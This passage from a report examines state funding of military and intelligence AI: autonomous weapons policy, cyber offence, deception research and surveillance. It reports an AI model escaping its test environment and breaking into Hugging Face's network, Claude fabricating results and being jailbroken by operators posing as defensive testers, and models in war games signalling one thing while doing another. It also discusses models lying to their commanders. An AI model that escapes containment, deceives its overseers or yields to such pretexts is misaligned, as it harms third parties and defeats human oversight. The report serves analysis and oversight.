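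The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time to evaluate them first. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include the Agent Network, and that as of August it had said nothing about their status. There is no public evidence yet of how the tool performs in real operations.

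### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend a base against a sudden missile attack. The 2023 revision created a working group to help with these reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment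 of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, though people often misunderstand this. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive itself, which defines weapons that need no further human intervention and sets out how to approve them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating, and that confusion over what counts as an autonomous weapon has become a serious gap as the Pentagon adds AI to its weapons.

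Maven and the Agent Network appear to fall outside the senior review because a person approves each strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal is reasonable because much of the Iran campaign's speed came from software, though reviewing every planning tool could be very slow.

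National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on June 5, 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon had published no new version by early December, so the 2023 text was apparently still in force. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to warn against a rapid rewrite that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

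The directive classifies weapons by who decides to fire, regardless of what training rewarded. A dogfighting agent trained purely to win would not count as autonomous if a pilot chose each target, while a weapon that runs on hand-written rules would count if it chose its own. Even a strict new version might therefore do little to control what goals a system acquires in training.

### Have combat goals met general capability?

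No publicly known system combines the general ability of a frontier model with a reward for winning fights. The dogfighter was trained with such a reward but lacks that general ability, and Claude, as the military used it in Iran, was not rewarded for winning fights.

Engineers could connect a language model to small policies trained to win without merging them. The language model might divide an officer's order into tasks and pass them to drones flown by those policies. This combination would be far more capable than the dogfighter alone, but the officer would still set the goal for the language model, which interprets the wider situation. Stopping the system would be partly an ordinary engineering problem, because the drones' policies can't interpret an order and would need a separate switch.

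One obstacle to training a frontier model itself on simulated battles, with victory as the reward, is deciding how to score them. In AlphaDogfight the simulator could measure damage exactly, and a skilled team still inadvertently taught its program to let beaten opponents escape. A campaign has no agreed score, because ground taken, losses, dead civilians and the risk of a wider war all matter and commanders disagree about how much. A model could become very good at maximising the wrong score and still lose the war. A secret programme might have attempted such training anyway, and the public record would probably not show it.

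## What do states pay AI to do in cyber operations?

Breaking into computer networks would be one of the easier places for an armed force to start if it wanted to train a frontier model to achieve an outcome instead of to help users. Success is easier to measure in a break-in, where the intruder either reaches the file or doesn't, than in a military campaign, which has no agreed measure of success. Frontier models also learn to write and check code in their ordinary commercial training.

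### Finding, repairing and exploiting a flaw

Suppose a hospital's booking program checks that a patient has logged in, but not that the record they open is their own. Finding the flaw means noticing the missing check, perhaps among millions of lines of code. Repairing it means adding the check without breaking anything the staff rely on. Exploiting it means using it to take other patients' records. This flaw would be easy to exploit, but an attacker on a well-defended network usually has to exploit several flaws in sequence and get past monitoring, so people often find flaws they can't use.

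All of this work depends on seeing where a program's behaviour departs from what its authors intended. Many reported flaws turn out to be false alarms, so careful defenders try to trigger each one on a test copy to prove that it is real, and an attacker would start the same way. A model that gets better at fixing bugs will therefore tend to get better at breaking in.

Public statements sometimes blur the difference between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity, had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities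 within hours, during a test that Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official had a reason to play the episode down, but this account is more specific than Warner's and seems more likely to be right.

### What the United States has paid for offence

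The White House promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to adopt AI agents for "network defense and disruption", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare headquarters, had already requested its first dedicated AI funding, $5 million for fiscal 2026. It planned to use the money to test commercial AI and organise its own data, according to MeriTalk. It requested $138 million for fiscal 2027 and expects the figure to fall to $124 million, $50 million and $47 million over the following three years, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026).

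These are requests, so they show intentions rather than spending. They also mix offence with defence. The 2027 request covers choosing targets and planning missions, but also analysing malicious software, giving staff access to language models at several levels of secrecy, and "model training". That last item could in principle pay for a model built to hack. A new frontier model is unlikely, because the four years of requests total $359 million and SiliconANGLE (2026) puts the hardware for a model like Mythos 5 in the billions. The money would easily cover fine-tuning an existing model. When the command appointed a new AI chief in September, an official said that everyone there was running their own "home brew" project (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*).

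The procurement record describes OpenAI's $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command as "AI platform training". This most likely means teaching staff to use a product, though it could mean adapting a model. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* points out that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the command, sits on OpenAI's board, and that the command attacked Iranian communications at the start of the war, but it doesn't connect OpenAI's work to those attacks. The contract doesn't show that the command bought a tool for breaking into computer systems.

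The start-up Twenty is much more open about its purpose. Former military hackers and security professionals founded it in 2024 to help the armed forces automate break-ins, and it signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million the next summer, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025). According to Griffin (2026), its customers are Cyber Command and the Navy, and its agents are meant to work on hundreds of targets at once. In Axios' *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* (2026), Twenty's chief executive said the founders wanted "to industrialize cyber warfare". The company hasn't described the AI in its software. It had raised $138 million by June 2026, so SiliconANGLE reasons that it probably isn't developing its own frontier model. More likely, it builds software around other companies' models.

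Griffin also relays reports of an older Pentagon project called IKE, whose contract was worth up to $190 million by 2024. Its AI could reportedly go ahead with an attack if it rated the chances of success as high. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that the Pentagon was paying for automated attack planning well before it had access to Mythos.

The NSA's use of Mythos is the most important case here because Mythos is a frontier model. In April, two sources told Axios that the agency was using Mythos Preview, an early version that Anthropic had limited to about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability (*Scoop*, 2026). At the time, the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was arguing in court that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. In June, the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two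 people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. Paganini cautions in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (2026) that the engineers may only be setting up the model, not working on live operations. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA has publicly confirmed the arrangement, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026).

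The NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then looked for weaknesses in Microsoft's, and later began exploring attacks, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. If these reports are right, the agency used a commercial model for defense and then considered it for offense, and nobody has reported that Anthropic retrained it in between.

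### What DARPA got for its money on defence

DARPA has paid for automated hacking contests since before language models could help with hacking. Its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge was the first hacking tournament played entirely by machines. The winner, Mayhem, became the first machine invited to a well-known contest for human hackers (DARPA, 2016).

The AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025 required teams to build systems that used language models to find and fix flaws in real C and Java software without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a scholarly study of the contest. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of code. The seven teams' systems together found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11.

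| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% |
| Planted flaws repaired | 25% | 68% |

The results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The 68% is a share of all 63 planted flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of the flaws found. The systems repaired about 80% of the planted flaws they found. The two rounds used different software, so the choice of problems may explain part of the improvement.

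The systems were also cheap to run. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the teams' computing bill for the final round at $359,000. Of that, $82,000 went on 1.9 million language model queries, at about four cents each. A successful task cost about $152, and a repair took 45 minutes on average. The top three teams won a combined $8.5 million, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models. DARPA therefore paid for software that directs existing commercial models, and a large part of the systems' ability came from the companies.

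The scoring gave most weight to quick, correct repairs, so the teams built systems that repair software flaws. They also earned points for proving that a flaw was real. DARPA had all seven systems released as open-source software so that defenders could adopt them, but attackers can also download the code and leave out the part that writes repairs. DARPA presumably judged that defenders would gain more, which is plausible because a program's maintainer can repair it for every user at once.

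### The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed that a group the company linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Anthropic said that a handful of the attacks succeeded and that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. The operators got past Claude's refusals by telling it that it was doing defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm.

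Critics in the security industry complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces others would need to confirm the attacks or search for them on their own networks. Outsiders also could not verify the link to the Chinese state. Some doubted how new the campaign was, because hackers have used scripts to automate routine steps for decades.

This last doubt also affects the 80 to 90% figure, which depends on what one counts. Suppose an operation takes 1,000 steps and people perform only ten, including choosing the victims and deciding what to steal. Claude would have done 99% of the steps but made few of the important decisions. Anthropic itself reported that Claude sometimes fabricated results, such as passwords that didn't work, so somebody had to check its output. The campaign is good evidence that a commercial assistant could do much of the work of an intrusion in 2025,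 but weaker evidence that it could run one on its own.

Later tests have made the larger claim easier to believe. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a frontier model completed every stage of an intrusion into a real network by itself. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that recommends more spending on AI for both attack and defence, so it has an interest in the finding. Misuse of commercial models has also continued. *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick, 2026) covers a September report in which Anthropic described hostile users getting help from Claude despite its safeguards.

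### Where the hostile purpose sat

| Case | Source of the hostile purpose | Evidence that anyone trained the model for intrusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Cyber Challenge | None, since the scoring favoured repair | None |
| Claude in the 2025 intrusions | The operators' instructions, disguised as defensive testing | None |
| Mythos at the NSA | The agency's instructions, if the reports are right | None in public |
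| Twenty's agents | Probably the customer's instructions and Twenty's software | Twenty hasn't described its AI |
| ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army programme | The Army's choice of targets | Unclear |

In the 2025 case, the operators had to hide their purpose from Claude because it had been trained against helping with such work. They would not have needed to do this with a model trained to break into systems.

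ECHOTRIBBLE is the closest thing on the public record to an AI system that a state is building for intrusion. Documents obtained for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) show Army Cyber Command asking contractors for agents that can move through computer networks by themselves and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling or deleting them. The command told bidders that the programme was "primarily focused" on offence. The Army had picked a bid by October 20, according to *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026). These reports don't establish how the underlying model learned its skills. A contractor could meet the description by giving a commercial model hacking tools and standing orders, which would make it an assistant put to violent use. The system would belong in the third grade only if the contractor trained the model itself and rewarded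 it for successful intrusion, whatever a user had asked for.

Army Cyber Command says that Task Force Lexington, its unit of about ten people, builds AI agents and trains each one "in a work role", according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). This "training" may mean fine-tuning a model, which ten people could do, or just writing instructions and testing the result. The agents the command has described search for intruders on the Pentagon's own network. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the command had "not turned any agents loose" to take risks on their own, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents*.

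Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then Cyber Command's AI chief, came closest to describing an AI trained specifically to hack. Responding to a worry about civilian targets, he said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that "if we train a model to go hack an entire country", the command would know beforehand about the hospitals and schools. He was speaking hypothetically, so his remark isn't evidence that such a model exists. He also ruled out releasing a tool with no human oversight.

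An AI model can evidently attack a third party as a step towards some other task, even if its developer trained it as an assistant. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As far as is publicly known, nobody had told it to attack that company. DefenseScoop reports that an Army official brought up the case while the service was seeking agents to defend its own networks. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that such failures make it "incredibly dangerous" to give agents a mandate to neutralise threats. His worry applies to ECHOTRIBBLE whether or not anyone trained its model for intrusion, because an agent ordered to reach one target still chooses how to get there.

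### Why pay for a separate hacking model?

Companies train models to code well because ordinary customers pay for it, and this training also makes the models better at hacking. SiliconANGLE describes Mythos 5, for example, as a general-purpose model. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that cheaper models had also improved dramatically by August 2026. A state that trained its own hacking model from scratch would have to keep up with each new general-purpose model, and soon with mid-priced ones too.

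Most of the known state money goes on the tools and software around AI models rather than on the models themselves. Booz Allen argues that the danger of a cyber system depends on its tools, controlling software and freedom to act, as well as on its model. Twenty sells roughly this kind of software and tooling, and DARPA's teams built similar systems. Cyber Command is building infrastructure that lets its operators switch between suppliers' models, which would be much less useful if the command expected to depend on one model of its own. Novotny said the infrastructure should even allow operators to use an open-source Chinese model if they wanted to.

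A state may still want more control than a commercial supplier offers. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The 2025 operators had to lie to Claude, and an agency with lawful orders would rather not depend on deceiving a model. The agency could solve both problems with its own copy of a model that refuses less, which would be a change in what the model is permitted to do.

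The argument for further training is stronger for stealth. Spies often want to stay in a foreign network undetected for years, and commercial customers have little reason to pay for that skill. An agency like the NSA also has records of its own past operations that no company could buy. Fine-tuning a commercial model on those records would produce a specialised assistant, and officers would still choose the networks. Rewarding a model for every day it stayed hidden in a simulated network, regardless of what an officer asked, would produce a non-assistant objective. That score would be easy to compute, but the training would not teach the model to leave a network when an officer told it to.

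## Do states fund AI that is built to deceive?

A program that hides in a foreign network deceives by passing for something harmless. Armed forces also mislead people directly, and used dummy tanks and false radio traffic to do so long before they had computers. *Military Deception* (2012), a US Joint Chiefs of Staff manual for commanders, defines military deception as deliberately misleading an adversary's decision-makers so that they do, or fail to do, something that helps the mission. An enemy general must therefore act on the false belief, for example by sending his reserves to the wrong place or leaving them where they are. A later edition, *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, clarifies that the target need not be a soldier. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the laws of war forbid some tricks, such as waving a white flag to lure an enemy into a trap.

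Influence operations try to change what the public believes, using invented stories or true but carefully chosen ones. US law and Pentagon policy generally prohibit the military from directing propaganda at Americans, though Americans can easily come across online posts written for foreigners.

### Instructed lies, learned lies and lies to the commander

An officer who wants the enemy to expect a landing on a northern beach might ask an AI assistant to write forty radio messages between units that don't exist. The messages are false, but the officer knows that, and the model is doing what he asked. A public chatbot might refuse, so he may need its permissions changed, but he doesn't need a model with a different goal.

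Someone who wants to deceive the public probably doesn't need a more skilful model. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* describes an experiment in which people could no longer reliably tell real images, audio and video from fakes made with publicly available tools. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) cites a 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus*, which found that language models can write text nearly as persuasive to Americans as real covert propaganda from abroad.

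A contractor could instead train a model on a non-assistant objective by running it through thousands of simulated campaigns and giving it a point whenever the enemy moves troops north. Nobody would tell the model to lie, but it would learn to send false radio messages if they earned more points than true ones.

Either model might also mislead the officer himself, for example by reporting that the enemy has moved north when it hasn't. An assistant could do this without being trained to deceive, if it had learned that people reward good news. No buyer wants this, and it conflicts with official US policy that AI should be controllable.

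### What US special operations forces asked for

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) has openly sought AI for propaganda. In 2023 it expressed interest in deepfake videos for influence operations and "digital deception". The next year, according to The Intercept (2024), a 76-page wish list from the Joint Special Operations Command asked for online personas that look like unique individuals but don't belong to real people. Each persona was to have several facial expressions, photos good enough for an identity card, and selfie videos with matching fake backgrounds that social media algorithms couldn't detect. Troops would use the personas to gather information from public online forums.

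By 2025 SOCOM also wanted the software to run much of the operation. In a list of technology it hoped to buy within five to seven years, it asked for AI agents that could read what people were posting, respond in line with military objectives and "suppress dissenting arguments". The agents should also be able to look up anyone who tried to discredit the messages and write a response aimed at that person. A SOCOM spokesman told The Intercept that Pentagon rules require human oversight of all such tools and that the operations do not target the American public.

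Both lists are requests, and The Intercept did not report that anyone had won a contract to meet them. An assistant with few refusals and access to social media accounts could do most of what SOCOM described. But SOCOM also wanted to test campaigns on simulated copies of individuals, groups and even "entire societies" before trying them on real people. The tool would still be an assistant if planners only read the results, but if a contractor trained the model using each simulated person's change of opinion as a reward, it would learn to persuade regardless of whether what it wrote was true. SOCOM did not request this in the published passages. Such training might also work badly, because the model could become very good at persuading other language models without getting better at persuading people.

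The military's record with human-run propaganda gives some idea of what the tools might achieve. In 2022 Twitter and Meta removed well over 100 accounts from an operation linked to the Pentagon, some with AI-generated profile photos. Almost nobody had engaged with them. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) examines a newer network of seven news sites, which apparently reaches people through advertising. Posts from the sites' main accounts on X drew more than 67 million views. The Spanish-language account of one site, Entorno Diario, got 56 million of those views from 227 posts. Its English account, apparently without paying for promotion, got 2,426 views from 135 posts.

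DiResta reviewed 42 of the site's promoted articles and found only one major factual error. The slant came mostly from the choice of stories, about 70% of which mentioned China, and from headlines that overstated the evidence. AI seems to have played a small part in the network. One site had an AI-generated newscaster on Instagram. Views aren't evidence that anyone changed their mind, and some users asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check the claims. If these operations mainly lack an audience, a model that is better at deception would not help them much.

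### GoLaxy and the Russian networks

The best-documented foreign case is GoLaxy, a Chinese company that grew out of a research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. It was selling software for monitoring public opinion to government and corporate clients as early as 2009, according to Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026). The researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson later found 399 pages of its internal papers. The papers are now at Vanderbilt University, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). In them, GoLaxy promotes a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that can direct messages at individual internet users.

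According to Taipei Times (2026), GoLaxy's data on Taiwan includes detailed files on 170 politicians, about 5,000 social media accounts marked as targets, and 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every resident. In Hong Kong, the company reportedly tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in 2020 to counter opposition to the new national security law (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1169*).

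Who paid for this and how much of it happened are less certain. According to Defense One (2025), the papers indicate that GoLaxy has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, but there is no public confirmation that the government controls it. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) reports that the company denies any affiliation with a government agency. Vanderbilt University (2025) says that GoLaxy "apparently" ran campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and The Record says only that it was "possibly" at work in the United States. Some of the strongest claims are GoLaxy's own descriptions of what it can do, which it has a reason to exaggerate to attract customers. The researchers told Lawfare that the effect is fundamentally difficult to measure.

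According to Goldstein, as reported by SC Media, GoLaxy uses systems like DeepSeek to create fake profiles and spread messages. If he is right, the company's advantage comes mostly from its files on its targets, not from the open-weight model that writes the posts. There is no public sign that GoLaxy has trained a model by rewarding it for successful deception.

The evidence on Russia is thinner. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that Russian, Chinese and Iranian groups had used its tools in covert influence campaigns, none of them particularly successful. The Russian groups were using a commercial assistant, evidently without much trouble from its refusals. Emerson Brooking, an Atlantic Council researcher and former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that Russia has been automating its influence operations with AI but that "the program is not very good".

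| Programme | Requested, bought or used | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US synthetic personas, 2024 | Requested | None |
| US AI-run influence tools, 2025 | Requested | None |
| Pentagon-linked news sites | Used, with AI in a small part | 67 million views on X, apparently mostly from advertising |
| GoLaxy's GoPro | Apparently used in Hong Kong and Taiwan, buyers unconfirmed | None made public |
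| Russian groups with OpenAI's tools | Used | No particular success, according to OpenAI |

### How a reward for winning can produce a bluff

The closest thing to state-funded research on learned deception is a DARPA project on the board game Diplomacy. In the game, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Before every move, they talk privately and make promises they are free to break. A player needs allies to make progress and usually has to betray them to win.

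Suppose a program playing Germany promises England that it will leave Norway alone. Keeping the promise is worth half a supply centre on average. Breaking it gains two centres if England believed the promise and left Norway undefended, but costs one if England was ready. If *p* is the chance that England believes it, then

average gain from lying = 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1

Lying is therefore better for Germany whenever *p* is above 50%. Over a long game, England would also stop cooperating with Germany after a betrayal. If Germany loses another 0.9 of a centre as a result, lying is better only when *p* is above 80%. Reinforcement learning would find roughly this threshold by trial and error, although the designers would have rewarded only supply centres and might never have thought about lying.

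In October 2021, DARPA asked for proposals for a project called Stabilizing Hostilities through Arbitration and Diplomatic Engagement, or SHADE (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Military researchers to use gaming concepts and artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2021). Seven teams spent 18 months building agents, which then played a tournament with two humans and five bots (Cunningham, *Game Night*). The funding was small. One Maryland researcher received $240,000 to work on an algorithm that looks ahead and estimates the value of each possible action (University of Maryland, 2022), and a support contract with the university could pay up to $1.65 million (HigherGov).

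The official aim was to help negotiators cope with deception. *ALLAN*, the page of one of the teams, at the University of Maryland, stresses that diplomats must identify deception by untrustworthy allies and adversaries. Jordan Boyd-Graber, who led that team, described the game Diplomacy as a place to develop defences against online misinformation, but he also said, "If we’re not doing it, other people will." *Should I Trust You?* (2025) reuses part of a Diplomacy program to flag proposals likely to be deceptive. A good detector could also be used to train another model to deceive, by rewarding it for proposals the detector fails to flag, though there is no evidence that DARPA has paid for this.

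That Diplomacy program was Cicero, which Meta, not the government, built and announced in 2022. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, found that Cicero had made a promise it did not plan to keep and had invented a girlfriend to explain an absence. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a study done with DARPA money, then tested how typical such behaviour was. In 24 games, 69 human players competed against copies of Cicero. Software compared each player's promises with their final moves and checked whether suggestions had changed the recipients' plans.

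| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken promise (%) | Attempts at persuasion that worked (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human to human | 1.5 | 21.1 |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Cicero to human | 0.8 | 10.9 |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6 | 7.0 |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games and broke fewer promises than people did. The comparison of broken promises is rough, because only about half of those the software flagged were real. But the human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans.

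Cicero is a weaker example of learned deception than its reputation suggests. One part of it chooses moves that should win, and a language model then writes messages to fit the plan. The language model learned mainly by imitating human players, so it may have picked up some of its lies from them. Some of the broken promises also came from plans that changed after Cicero made the promise. Its messages hardly affected its results. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful kind of messaging added about 0.2 of a supply centre, whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Rewarding a program for winning does little to teach it to lie well if its messages barely affect the score.

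### Commercial models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested whether ordinary commercial models would mislead an opponent without being trained to. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it would do (the signal) and chose what it would actually do (the action). It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each one a hidden number, such as 0 for returning to the starting positions, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out war.

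Payne counted a signal as honest if the action came within 50 points of it. By this measure, GPT-5.2's signals were honest 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's signals were honest less often when the stakes were higher. Its actions below 200 points matched its signals 84% of the time, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 points went further than it had signalled. In one game it signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened its rival's cities.

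Payne describes this deception as spontaneous, which seems too strong. The models in the game had to give a signal and an action separately, so they had a chance to lie on every turn. One leader's description also included the words "cunning" and "unpredictable". The models still had to choose when to lie, and they evidently chose quite differently.

A more serious problem is that a rival saw each signal only on the following turn, together with the action. A false signal could therefore affect the rival's later guesses, but not its guess about the turn the signal referred to. In one game GPT-5.2 threatened a nuclear strike but used only conventional forces, and on the next turn it launched several nuclear strikes that Gemini hadn't predicted. Gemini had apparently learned to treat GPT-5.2's threats as bluffs. But GPT-5.2 had announced the nuclear strikes truthfully, and the game's rule for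 random accidents then turned them into all-out war. It's hard to know whether GPT-5.2 had planned to be underestimated or had just changed its plan.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm conclusions about every pattern, and newer models may behave differently. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a commercial assistant can say one thing and do another when a game rewards it. It doesn't show how well the same models would fool a real government, which would have satellites and spies and would remember more than five turns.

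### Could a model deceive enemies and stay honest with its commander?

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to mislead an opponent and then checked whether it was honest with the people in charge. Payne's games hint that a model can deceive an opponent and still be honest with the people running it. The models wrote private explanations of their choices for Payne, often frankly. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". But the models had nothing to gain by misleading Payne, and he notes that a stated reason may not be what produced the decision.

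Anyone training a model to deceive enemies would also have to reward it for reporting honestly to commanders, which requires recognising false reports. Suppose the model gains one point for every false report of success and loses five each time inspectors catch one. False reports would raise its score on average unless inspectors caught at least one in five. Inspectors could probably catch that many in a simulator, which records what the enemy did and why. It would be much harder in a real war, because a commander often can't tell whether an enemy general moved north because he believed fake radio traffic or because he had already decided to.

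Designers could avoid some of the difficulty by separating the planning from the writing, as Meta did with Cicero. That separation let Wongkamjan and colleagues log Cicero's intended moves directly. A commander could do the same if a separate program chose the plan and the language model only wrote the messages. A single frontier model that did both would produce no such log, and its description of its plans might be incomplete or wrong.

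Tests in calm conditions might also fail to show whether a model trained to deceive an enemy would be honest with its own side. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in Payne's open-ended games that it lost all of them, but it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and won 75% of those. A model could similarly report honestly throughout an exercise but stop doing so when it was about to fail. Training a model to behave harmfully on a narrow task can also make it behave harmfully on others, which is another reason to doubt that it would lie only to the enemy.

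Even ordinary AI assistants can mislead commanders. Brooking warned that officers who use AI to understand an unfamiliar country may be told "what they already want to hear". Rewarding a model for deception would probably make this fault harder to find. An officer who wants forty fake radio messages therefore has good reason to request them from an assistant that is otherwise trained to be honest.

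## What do intelligence and security services train AI to watch for?

GoLaxy's most valuable asset was apparently its files on the people it wanted to influence. Security services routinely compile such files, and AI now does several parts of the work. Developers usually train a separate, fairly small model for each part.

| Task | What training rewards | A typical mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match a face or voice | Telling whether two recordings come from one person | Confusing two cousins |
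| Link records to a person | Telling whether two records concern one person | Merging two men who share a name and a birthday |
| Flag a message | Agreeing with the labels people gave to sample messages | Taking a joke for a threat |
| Score a person | Predicting who belongs to a group, from known examples | Suspecting a plumber who often changes phones |

A face matcher, for example, turns each photograph into a list of a few hundred numbers. Training penalises it when two pictures of one person give very different lists, or when pictures of two people give similar ones. In use, the system reports a match if

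distance(new face, stored face) < *t*

where the operator chooses *t*. Raising *t* catches more of the people the service wants and stops more strangers.

Linking records can reveal a lot even without much AI. *Smart policing with Chinese characters*, by the blogger netaskari, describes screenshots from a 2018 book about a police system in Hunan province. The system's overview shows an officer how many "ex-convicts", "drug addicts" and "ethnic minorities" live in the area.

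None of the rewards in the table depends on what a user asked for, so these models have a non-assistant objective. But they are at least as narrow as the dogfighting program. A face matcher, for example, can't read a letter or plan an arrest.

### A million people and a hundred targets

Suppose a service is looking for 100 people in a city of one million, and its detector correctly classifies 99% of targets and 99% of everyone else. It flags 99 of the targets. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, all of them innocent, which is 9,999 people.

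chance that a flagged person is a target = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

A second detector of the same quality, applied only to the flagged people, would leave 98 targets and about 100 innocent people. These figures hold only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on phone records, both will probably flag the plumber who changes phones.

People can check the list instead, but it has 10,098 names. One officer would finish in 56 hours by spending 20 seconds on each name, as some Israeli officers reportedly did with names from Lavender. Spending half an hour on each would take almost three working years.

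The calculation also depends on knowing the right answers. Sellers at a Beijing police exhibition in June 2026 claimed that their cameras could measure a suspect's vital signs and "core motivation", according to Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*. A developer can check a pulse reading against a medical device but has no comparable way to check a motive, so an accuracy figure for motive detection would mean very little.

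### Unit 8200's language model

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, has trained a language model on the communications it intercepts. The fullest public account is +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a 2025 investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, had described it at a Tel Aviv conference in 2024.

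The Israeli army first tried to use a commercial model, but OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or let the unit put it on an offline internal system. The army later bought access to OpenAI's technology through Microsoft. Existing models also handled the standard Arabic used in newspapers but not spoken dialects. When the Gaza war began in October 2023, the unit called up reservists who built language models in their civilian jobs. The co-founder of AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company, confirmed that some of his employees worked on the project during reserve duty.

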